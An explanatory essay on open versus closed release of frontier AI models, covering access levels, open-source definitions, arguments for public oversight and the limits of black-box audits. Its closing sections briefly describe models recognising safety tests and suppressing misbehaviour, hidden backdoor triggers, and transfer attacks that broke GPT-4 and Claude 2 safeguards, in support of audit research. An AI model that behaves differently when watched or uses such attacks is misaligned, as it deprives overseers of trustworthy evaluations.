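# Closed and open access to frontier AI models and their training data: public oversight, outside contribution and privacy

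## What can an AI developer release, and what do most keep closed?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most people use these models through chat services like ChatGPT and Claude, which run them on the company's computers. Some developers let anyone download the model and run it on their own machines. A few also publish the data and programs they used to make it. The developers of the strongest models do neither, and even those who release a model usually keep its training data private. These choices affect who can check how a model works, who can build on it and who can misuse it, and AI researchers have argued over them since at least 2019.

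### Training, and what it leaves behind

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training is the search for good weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs an enormous collection of documents through the model. At each step the model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give the actual next token a higher probability.

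Developers then fine-tune the finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. OpenAI outlined both stages in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It pre-trained the model on public internet data and data licensed from other companies, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Measures against misuse are called safeguards, and they include these trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and bans on abusive accounts. The later stages of training can be substantial. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by putting the earlier Kimi K3 through more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task,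 according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

A developer can publish or withhold several things separately. The weights are the model itself, and anyone who has them can run it and alter it. The training code includes the programs that clean and select the data as well as those that train the model. The training data is all the text, images and other material the model learned from, including the conversations and ratings used late in training. Many developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from intermediate points in training. Researchers can use them to tell when a model learned something. Once a model is in use, the organisation running it accumulates logs of what people ask and what the model answers. No one else has these usage records, so when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer has none to share.

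Developers can also release documentation, which ranges from a short summary to a long technical report. They differ widely in how much they document, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on it. Thin documentation can mislead if it gives only one score for a model whose performance varies with its settings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists scores for two models at three settings of reasoning effort. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the larger model scored 56.3% at the lowest setting and 95.8% at the highest.

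Developers have different reasons for withholding different parts of an AI system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups these parts by what outsiders can do with them. Details of the training data, and of the workers who rated the model's answers, help outsiders analyse risks, but developers may withhold them over intellectual property, consent or privacy. Training code and settings help outsiders build a copy, which raises concerns about competition, intellectual property and misuse. The grouping is rough, since rebuilding the same model also requires its original data.

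Some training data can leak even when the developer withholds it. A model can store passages closely enough to reproduce them (memorisation), and outsiders can sometimes recover those passages from the model (extraction).

### The ladder of access

Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, arranged generative AI systems announced between 2018 and 2022 on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Five of the levels are ordered by how much access they give. The other, staged release, describes a timetable more than a kind of access.

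At the most closed level, the developer uses the model only internally. Outsiders may not know the model exists, and those who do depend on what the developer chooses to show. Solaiman's examples from 2022 include Google's image generator Imagen. She warned that developers can pick flattering samples, for instance by showing only animals or human silhouettes, which give little insight into what a system generally does.

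Hosted chat comes next. It gives outsiders only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but nothing more. Chatting takes no technical skill, so many more people can try the model and notice its faults. But *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that a chat page can hide content filters layered on top of the model. Users may then mistake a filter's behaviour for the model's.

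A programming interface, or API, lets an outsider's software send requests to a model. This is still black-box access in most cases, but a researcher can put thousands of questions to the model and count the results. Some interfaces also allow fine-tuning on the developer's servers. Careful measurement can reveal facts that the developer did not disclose. According to Solaiman, testing software from EleutherAI, a research collective, made it possible to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. The developer can log every request, limit the rate and cut off an account. That control also makes structured access possible, in which a developer gives chosen outsiders deeper access under agreed conditions without publishing the model.

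A model on any of these three rungs is a closed model. On the fourth rung are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their users have white-box access, meaning that they can inspect the weights and internal computations. They can fine-tune the model however they like, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and keep using the same version for as long as they want. They can also remove the safeguards without the developer seeing it.

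Someone who is free to download a model may not have the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues worked out the hardware needed for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, it needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 35 H100s, which would cost roughly $875,000 at the same prices. Heavier compression would lower that cost, and a user can rent the chips or pay another company to host the model. Still, few university groups could afford to study the largest open-weight models on their own equipment. Small models need far less hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a consumer device with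 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models in academic research.

At the most open level, the developer publishes everything. Outsiders can then search the data, trace a behaviour to its likely source and try to repeat the training. Solaiman's main examples came from groups founded to be open. These included BigScience, a project in which more than 1,000 researchers built the multilingual model BLOOM, and EleutherAI, which published its early models along with their training dataset, the Pile. The Pile is about 1.3 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so storage was no great obstacle to sharing it.

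Releasing a model's weights is a bigger step than offering an API. A developer can withdraw an API at any time, but nobody can close or effectively contain a model once it is open, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Much of the argument about release therefore concerns marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends in *AI openness* that governments assess releases partly on that basis.

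### Open weights and open source

News reports and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has stricter criteria. Under its Open Source AI Definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", an account of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

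Data information does not have to include all the data. It has to describe all of it: where it came from, what it covers, how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or for sale, and state where to get it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows:

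- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must give full details of where to find it.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. The same duty applies.
- Unshareable data, such as medical records that identify patients. For this a detailed description is enough.

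The Initiative had two reasons for requiring only a description of the training data. Privacy and copyright law often let a developer train on data that it may not share, so a rule requiring all the data would keep open-source AI out of fields like medicine and confine it to what the Initiative considers a tiny niche. The Initiative also rejects the comparison between training data and source code. Programmers change a conventional program by editing its source code, whereas people changing a trained model normally start from its weights and train it further. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the Initiative rated the training and data-processing code as more important for modifying a system than the data itself.

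Critics reply that nobody can fully reproduce a model without all the data, and that transparency and security suffer. The Initiative answers that its older software definition never required full reproducibility either, and that a hospital could use a good description to assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. This is a reasonable defence of the right to modify a system, but a weaker one of the right to study it. The Initiative itself grants that shareable data is the best way to let users study a system. If a developer supplies only a description, the public cannot search the data for a particular name, book or test question, and has to trust that the description is accurate.

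Few well-known models meet even this standard. When volunteers tried out the definition, Pythia from EleutherAI, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project passed. BLOOM would probably have passed with different licence terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible licences, or both. The Initiative stresses that these results are not certifications.

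The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo that the extra components made possible. Researchers added new information to the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full dataset and the checkpoints because the final weights would have shown only the end state.

### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

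The release of AI models became a public controversy in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the dataset. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company said it feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It delayed the full release to allow time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). OpenAI released larger versions over nine months, up to the full 1.5 billion parameters, after finding "minimal evidence of misuse". Solaiman's timeline shows that developers, especially large companies, closed their language models more often from then on, while models under six billion parameters generally stayed open. When OpenAI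 released GPT-4 in March 2023, it stopped disclosing even basic details such as the model's size, hardware, training method and how the dataset was built. Its technical report cited both "the competitive landscape" and safety, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

Since then, developers have partly moved towards more open release. By 2025 more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) were open-weight, by the OECD's count, though that count doesn't measure how capable the models are. In August 2025 OpenAI itself released the weights of two gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters was the largest open model up to that point. Moonshot first offered it through chat and an API, and promised to release the weights later that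 month. Three days after the launch, demand had exceeded the company's computing capacity and it stopped taking new subscribers, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Krywko suggests there is a commercial motive for giving such a model away, because other companies can then run it on their own hardware and spread it further than Moonshot could. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 still trailed the best closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

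The best closed models still score higher than the best open-weight ones. On 3 December 2026 the highest-scoring publicly available model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is closed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed frontier. The best American one, Ergo, which Amazon (2026) had released two days earlier, was about six months behind. Kimi and most of the other strong open-weight models are Chinese. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest among models whose weights had already been released. These comparisons cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

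## Why might the public have a right to examine frontier models?

Many arguments for opening frontier models treat openness as a means to other benefits. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) lists democratic accountability, competition, research and better security among them. The security argument, for example, depends on outsiders preventing more harm than they cause. If they don't, the same reasoning supports keeping models closed.

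Another argument is that developers owe the public openness, whatever its results. Courts hold trials in public partly because open trials may be more accurate, but also because people who live under the courts' rulings are entitled to see how judges reach them. If AI developers have a similar duty, they can't escape it just by showing that their private decisions were good. A serious enough danger could still outweigh the duty, but the developer would have to show that the danger exists.

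People defend a public right to examine frontier models on grounds of accountability, reciprocity and the concentration of power. All of these arguments combine moral premises with factual ones, and evidence could show that the factual premises are false.

### Accountability

The argument from accountability runs as follows:

1. Those who hold power over people owe them an account of how they use it, and someone must be able to check that account.
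2. Frontier developers hold such power.
3. Only people whom the developer does not choose can check its account.
4. So frontier developers owe independent people access to their models.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a detailed defence of the moral duty to give an account. Lazar, a philosopher, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Lazar argues that to justify their power, the powerful must not only use it for good ends but also follow proper rules (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to be in charge (proper authority). A wise and kind dictator may do a lot of good, but people still have reason to object to living under one.

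Lazar adds a publicity requirement for cases where someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether the power is legitimate and properly authorised. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter wardens at random, tells only the wardens, and keeps no record. When a warden orders you to pick up some litter, neither of you can establish that the warden has authority. Lazar concludes that the town has not given the wardens any authority.

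His real example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to Australians it classed as having received too much in benefits. A class action revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule the government had no right to apply. Nobody could have made that objection without knowing the rule.

Whether frontier developers hold governing power is largely a factual question. Lazar argues that a company governs when it sets and enforces the norms for some part of life, and he counts an AI model's refusals as governing. When GPT-4 declined a request, the user could not tell whether the cause was a filter, the original training or later fine-tuning, and the refusals matched OpenAI's published terms only loosely.

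A sceptic could reply that a shop doesn't govern its customers by refusing to stock something, because they can go elsewhere. So it matters how easily people can switch models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that only 35.8% of applications used at least two models in the latest month. Most applications evidently stay with one model, but this doesn't tell us whether they would find it hard to switch.

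Developers might also say that users agreed to the terms of service. Lazar replies that agreement counts for little when the only alternative is to stay out of digital life, and that people who share their own data also reveal things about others who never agreed.

A model's power over people is most obvious when a public agency uses it to decide who gets a visa or a benefit. The agency has the primary duty to explain the decision to the people affected. The developer's duty follows from the agency's, since the agency can't explain a decision if the developer won't tell it how the model works.

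The philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, support the premise about independence. She argued that institutions should account for themselves to people with independent judgement and enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it.

Taken literally, though, the premise is too strong, because companies commonly choose their own financial auditors. This is tolerable because the law licenses auditors, sets out what they must see and can punish them for negligence. A developer could likewise pick its evaluators from an approved list, as long as it couldn't withhold material from them or suppress what they found. How lenient evaluators are toward the companies that select them is another factual question. Independence also costs money. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues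 that universities and public-interest researchers need enough computing capacity of their own to test a company's claims without relying on it.

Even if all the premises hold, they support something well short of release to everyone. Lazar says that developers can give explanations to the community's representatives. A country's armed forces, for example, should explain their use of AI to elected representatives in a secure setting, without telling the enemy. He also doesn't think the public needs a technical account of a model's internal workings. It needs to know:

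- what rules the system applies;
- what data the developer trained it on;
- whether it treats similar cases alike;
- which people made the important choices.

A developer could provide much of this without publishing any weights, for instance through structured access. The argument for full release needs a further premise, that no selected group of inspectors would be independent or capable enough. Someone who thinks governments and AI companies are too close may well accept that premise, but it also needs evidence.

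### Reciprocity

Another argument starts from where the models came from:

1. Developers built frontier models out of what the public wrote and made.
2. People who supply the material for something valuable have a claim on the result.
3. So the public has a claim on frontier models, which includes a right to examine them.

The premise that the public supplied the training material is broadly true of models like GPT-4, which OpenAI trained partly on public internet data. But developers also pay for some of their data, and they employ people to write and rate answers. Outsiders can't work out the proportions while the data stays secret. Most authors also can't find out whether a model was trained on their work, which makes it hard for them to claim anything in return. Reciprocity is therefore a fairly direct reason for developers to disclose what is in the training data, but a less direct reason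 to publish the weights.

The moral premise is too broad. A novelist who learned to write from library books doesn't owe their authors a share of her income or a look at her drafts. Defenders can answer that AI companies copied enormous numbers of whole works and sell a product that may compete with the people who made them. These differences make it more plausible that the companies owe something, but they don't settle what the companies owe.

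If the public is owed something for its contribution to AI models, that could simply be money. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) observes that generative AI draws economic value from "centuries of human effort" and treats this as a reason to share the profits. It describes two ways to do so. Companies could pay creators for including their work in licensed datasets, or they could join the Windfall Clause, a proposed agreement binding them to donate a meaningful portion of their profits once those profits passed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. A company could do both and still keep its models closed. It could also offer free use of its models and say that this compensated the public. Anyone who bases a right of examination on reciprocity therefore has to explain why payment or free use would not be enough.

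If supplying material gives people a say over what developers do with it, those who object to publishing the data have a say too. Suppose a woman described her illness in an online support group years ago, and a developer's software collected the post. She may not want it in a dataset that her employer can search. Many privacy scholars would side with her, because they judge a use of information by the setting in which people shared it. Other contributors can't waive her claim by voting to publish, because the public's claim on the data is made up of the claims of particular people.

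### Concentration

The third argument is about how few companies control the technology:

1. A few firms control the most capable models.
2. By keeping those models closed, the firms decide what everyone else may use and know.
3. So few firms should not have that much control.
4. Opening the models would spread the control more widely.
5. So developers should open them.

This argument recommends openness partly as a way to disperse power, so it depends heavily on whether opening models would do that.

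James Landay, a director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argues against closed models in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (Stanford HAI, 2026). A small number of firms decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values go into the model. The longer people use one service, the more of their history it holds and the more they lose by leaving. Governments can also cut off access through these firms. In 2026 an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Nobody can switch off a model this way once people have downloaded it.

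Spending figures support the claim that a few firms dominate. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found that open-weight models received only about 15% of the money spent. Measuring by the amount of text processed overstated their economic weight roughly threefold. Measured in dollars, concentration among model makers rose by 72%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, found that closed models tended to get the high-value tasks while open ones did large volumes of cheaper work. A 10% lower price went with only about 0.5–0.7% more use, so low prices alone do not win many customers. These figures probably understate the importance of open models somewhat, because people who run a model on their own machines pay nothing to OpenRouter.

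Open models can keep big firms' prices down even when few customers switch to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains this as bargaining, in which a closed provider has to limit its prices to keep customers who could move to a free model that is nearly as good. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. It also points to evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models to save money.

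Price is only one part of a firm's power. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West argued in 2024 that openness alone does not break up the concentration of power in AI. They granted that people can inspect, reuse and build on a really open system, but the companies that own the computing power still decide who can train the next large model, and those with established products and cloud services have the easiest route to users. In an earlier version of the argument, which Trivedi and Meysenburg summarise, the three used the term "openwashing" for developers taking credit for openness while giving access that is closed in practice.

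Computing power is a particularly stubborn problem because chips, electricity and data centres are very expensive. Even though the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are free, for example, running it requires dozens of chips that someone has to pay for. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* describes a cycle in which computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments buy more computing power. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that computing power is easy to meter and withhold, so its owners tend to keep control of it unless others make a deliberate effort to pool it.

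The original developer also keeps a good deal of influence over an open model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that the developer chose the training data, the methods for shaping the model's behaviour and the terms of use, and that these choices carry values. Users can change some of this by fine-tuning the model, but very few could afford to retrain it from scratch with different choices.

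Landay draws a similar conclusion about models that are only downloadable: "Same concentration of power, different flag." He wants developers to release their training data and code too, and he wants universities to build advanced models. Releasing the data and code would let more people check and learn from the work, but it wouldn't give them the computing power to repeat it, so his proposal for universities would need substantial funding. Opening models weakens some kinds of control, such as the power to set a high price or withdraw a product, but does much less to change who can build the next model.

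### Democratising access or democratising decisions

AI companies often call the release of a model "democratisation". Seger and colleagues found that people use the word for four things. Democratising *use* means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratising *development* means helping more people to design and build it. Democratising *profits* means sharing out the money. Democratising *governance* means giving the people AI affects more influence over how it is used, developed and shared.

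These aims can conflict, because a public that has a say may decide to restrict access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Only a fairly small group, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would gain much from using it directly, and someone could repurpose it to find new poisons. A society could reasonably keep the tool in a controlled setting and make the resulting medicines widely available. They argue that governance should take precedence over the other three aims, whose value depends on the interests and wishes of the people affected.

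When a company publishes a model's weights on its own initiative, even in the name of democracy, it decides for everyone else, just as a company that withholds them does. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended his company's decision to publish its image generator, Stable Diffusion, by warning against having "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and nobody could reverse its decision afterwards.

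Seger and colleagues describe several ways for the public to take part in deciding whether to release a model's weights. Existing legislatures and regulators could decide, although their decisions apply only within their jurisdiction and downloaded weights can spread beyond it. An assembly of ordinary people, chosen by lot to represent the population and advised by experts, could also decide. Any such body would need reliable information about the models to decide well. So democratic governance is also a reason for independent examination, even if the public then votes to keep the weights closed.

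### Property and trade secrets

Developers can object that the models belong to them. They paid for the research and the computing, and competitors would benefit if developers had to reveal how they built the models.

Owners normally have a right to keep others from using their property, but they still have duties to the people it affects. A restaurant owner, for example, has to let the health inspector into the kitchen. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to inform decisions about holding defendants before trial. Its maker keeps the workings secret as intellectual property. A defendant's interest in knowing why a court locked them up is surely stronger than a company's interest in hiding a formula from its rivals. Inspectors can also protect the secret by working under confidentiality rules. The property objection is therefore weak against independent access but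 much stronger against publication, which gives the product to competitors.

The objection also has an economic version. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) sets out the standard reasoning that if anyone can copy a new idea at once, a firm earns less from it and may invest less in finding the next one. A rule that forced developers to be open could therefore slow research.

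A firm that shares its ideas can still profit from having them first, before others catch up, and it can sell related products or services. Open laboratories also find it easier to hire researchers, who like to publish because it builds their reputations. Openness reduces duplicated work as well. Bostrom, a philosopher, judged that forcing firms to be open would have an ambiguous effect on progress, but that a firm choosing to be somewhat more open would plausibly speed it up. He was mostly discussing source code and scientific ideas, though. A developer that releases the weights of a frontier model gives away a finished and very expensive product, so it could well lose more income.

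Lazar accepts that secrecy also helps prevent manipulation. If businesses knew exactly how a search engine ranked pages, they would manipulate the rankings, and people would do the same to a filter that blocks dangerous requests. This is a reason not to publish the details, but the operator could still explain the system to the public's representatives.

### Transparency without trust

O'Neill's lectures raise a more basic doubt about openness. She argued that deception is the main threat to trust, and that transparency may do little to limit it even though it destroys secrecy. People who know the public will read their words may choose them more carefully and less honestly. Institutions can also release so much information that nobody can tell what is true. She thought trust was reasonable when we can trace a particular claim to its source and check it.

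In *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts who must justify themselves to the public may stop acting on reasons that the public wouldn't understand, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, the American organisation Charity Navigator for years rated charities mainly by how much of each donation reached the people it was meant for. This measure looked sensible to donors but pushed charities to cut spending on staff and systems they needed to work well. An AI developer judged on a simple public score for safety or openness could likewise improve its score while neglecting problems the score doesn't measure.

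These are good objections to producing more reports and rankings, but weaker objections to letting outsiders examine the model and its data. A report about a dataset is the company's own description, written for an audience. Researchers who can search the dataset can check that description for themselves, which is the kind of active checking O'Neill recommends. They would still need some way to confirm that the company had given them the data it used. Not every member of the public has to do the checking. Most people have neither the time nor the skill to analyse a model's weights, and would rely on specialists even if the developer published the weights.

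Nguyen thinks transparency is worth its drawbacks when the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The stakes in frontier AI are high, but it is hard for outsiders without access to tell how likely developers are to mislead the public.

### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom judges openness by whether it would make the arrival of extremely capable AI go better or worse, and his main worry is safety. If all the competitors have the same algorithms and code, they will be closer together, and a leading developer might be unable to stop and fix a problem without losing its lead. Suppose that making a system safe takes six months of extra work after everything else is finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with rivals just behind may be overtaken by someone less careful. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the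 same problem.

Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so the leader in Bostrom's example would lose its lead well before it finished the safety work. The publication of weights is one reason leads are this short, and close competition among closed developers is another.

Bostrom also argued that openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Outsiders may be especially useful for safety work. A developer gets much less feedback about whether its system is safe than about whether it is capable, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. Outsiders are less likely to share its optimism. He was less sure how openness would affect the balance of power. When everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, which favours those who are already rich and powerful. But if only one clever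 idea is missing, openness gives a small group a better chance of finding it.

Bostrom recommended different policies for different kinds of openness. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, and openness about a project's goals and how it is run seemed generally good. Sharing source code and scientific results could make the race more dangerous in its final stages. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. The accountability argument supports much the same arrangement, but for a different reason. If outside supervision turned out to make AI more dangerous, Bostrom would have to reconsider, whereas Lazar would hold that the developer still had a duty to accept it, though a serious enough danger could outweigh that duty.

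## What can outsiders establish about a model they can only query?

Anyone with an account can test a closed model. If a user gets it to explain how to make a weapon, the public learns, without access to the weights, that the model can do this. A developer could argue that this gives outsiders enough access. Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) quotes the company as saying that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs, and calls the claim unsubstantiated.

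Outsiders can use queries to show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it is much harder to use them to show that a model is safe or to find out why it gave a particular answer.

### Why results from closed models are hard to rely on

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles to research on closed models that take in text and return only text, as a chat page does. APIs that return more than text remove some of the difficulty.

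One obstacle is that the model may change, because developers regularly update their services and haven't always announced it. On a test of whether numbers are prime, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. An audit could therefore go out of date without the auditor knowing. Developers also retire old models, and then nobody can repeat the research done on them. A developer could fix this by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable time, and giving people good reason to believe that nothing had changed. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that did all this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, also calls for evaluations tied to a fixed version.

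Outsiders also can't easily tell which part of a product caused an answer. The developer usually puts hidden instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the user's message. The product may also include filters, web search, a calculator and an undisclosed method for choosing among likely words. If a chat service refuses to help with a cyberattack, for example, the refusal could come from the model's training or from a filter. A trained refusal will probably persist when someone changes the product around the model, but if a filter is responsible, the model may help anyone who gets past it.

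Finally, closed services withhold information that researchers need. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, but a chat page shows only the resulting text. A doctor using a model for diagnosis would want to know how much more probable its first answer was than its second. The doctor could ask the model for a percentage, but the number it writes may not match the probability it calculated.

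Researchers can also use the probabilities to test what a model has learned without relying on its ability to answer questions about it. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater to use instead. A researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves", which is odd but possible, a higher probability than "water", which wouldn't work. The model's most probable answer alone wouldn't reveal this. Some APIs report probabilities for the text they produce, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that let researchers look up the probability of any word they chose.

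They conclude that the choice of model should depend on what the researcher wants to learn:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version problem is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the product | Yes |
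| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if the developer also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may take the training data or code as well |

A closed model is good enough for finding a mathematical proof, since anyone can check the proof without knowing how the model produced it. Closed models can be the better choice for studying how AI affects people or for demonstrating a harm, because they are what most people use. A single recorded case of a popular chatbot giving dangerous medical advice is worth knowing about, even if the developer changes the model the next day.

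Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. This is sensible for someone studying language models in general, but a safety auditor often can't follow it, because testing a different model won't show whether the most capable closed model is dangerous. Their standard is also stricter than some safety decisions require. A regulator deciding whether to delay a launch can learn something useful from a test of the current version, even if nobody can repeat that test in two years.

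### What 10,000 safe answers can rule out

Suppose an auditor sends a model 10,000 queries and gets no dangerous answers. If the model gives dangerous answers at a rate *p* and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, or about 3 in 10,000. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, the test therefore can't rule out 300,000 dangerous answers a day.

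The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three billion queries without a failure. Auditors who have the weights would need just as many, but they can run as many queries as their hardware allows. Limits on how fast outsiders can query a closed model may prevent statistically significant results, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

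The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones people will really send. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what happens when they don't. Imagine a model that behaves safely except when a query contains some trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test queries and a larger share δ of real ones. A self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone in a snowy region has this problem, with snow as the trigger. Let *L* be how much more harm the model does when triggered, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an auditor draws *m* random test queries, no method of estimating the real risk can guarantee an average error smaller than

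(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If the trigger appears in one test query in a million but one real query in ten, and always leads to harm (*L* = 1), this minimum error is still about 2.3 percentage points after 100,000 test queries. The auditor probably hasn't seen the trigger, so a model that is always safe looks the same as one that fails in a tenth of real use. The auditor would need about three million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger.

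But auditors can follow up on suspicious answers instead of picking queries at random. For these auditors, the minimum error that Srivastava proves is much smaller, at most a quarter of ε*L*. To show that even they could miss a common danger, Srivastava has to assume that someone has hidden the trigger using cryptography. That assumption might fit a deliberate backdoor, but probably not an ordinary fault.

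Srivastava also proves that an auditor who can inspect the model's internal workings needs only a limited number of samples. If the auditor has a perfect detector for the trigger, just under a million samples are enough to estimate the risk to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But this auditor starts with a detector and may also sample from real use, which the black-box auditor cannot do. The proof therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from seeing inside the model.

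A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise safety tests and suppress misbehaviour during them. If a model does this, even a very long run of safe answers is weak evidence that it will behave safely in real use. The paper proposes that auditors check the model's internal activity for signs that it can tell tests from real use, which requires white-box access.

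Statistical forecasting can partly make up for small tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, so testers can extrapolate to much larger numbers. The paper's forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. At that ratio, a test of 10,000 queries would support a forecast for ten million, which is still only 1% of a billion. The method should be easier to use when testers can read the model's output probabilities, since a very unlikely answer may never turn up in a sample.

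### What access to the weights adds

In 2024, Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques that auditors can use only if they can see inside a model. Some use gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of the calculation would change the result. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to work out which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. Without the weights, the auditor has to try one prompt after another. Auditors can partly get around this by developing an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one. Researchers broke through the safeguards of GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

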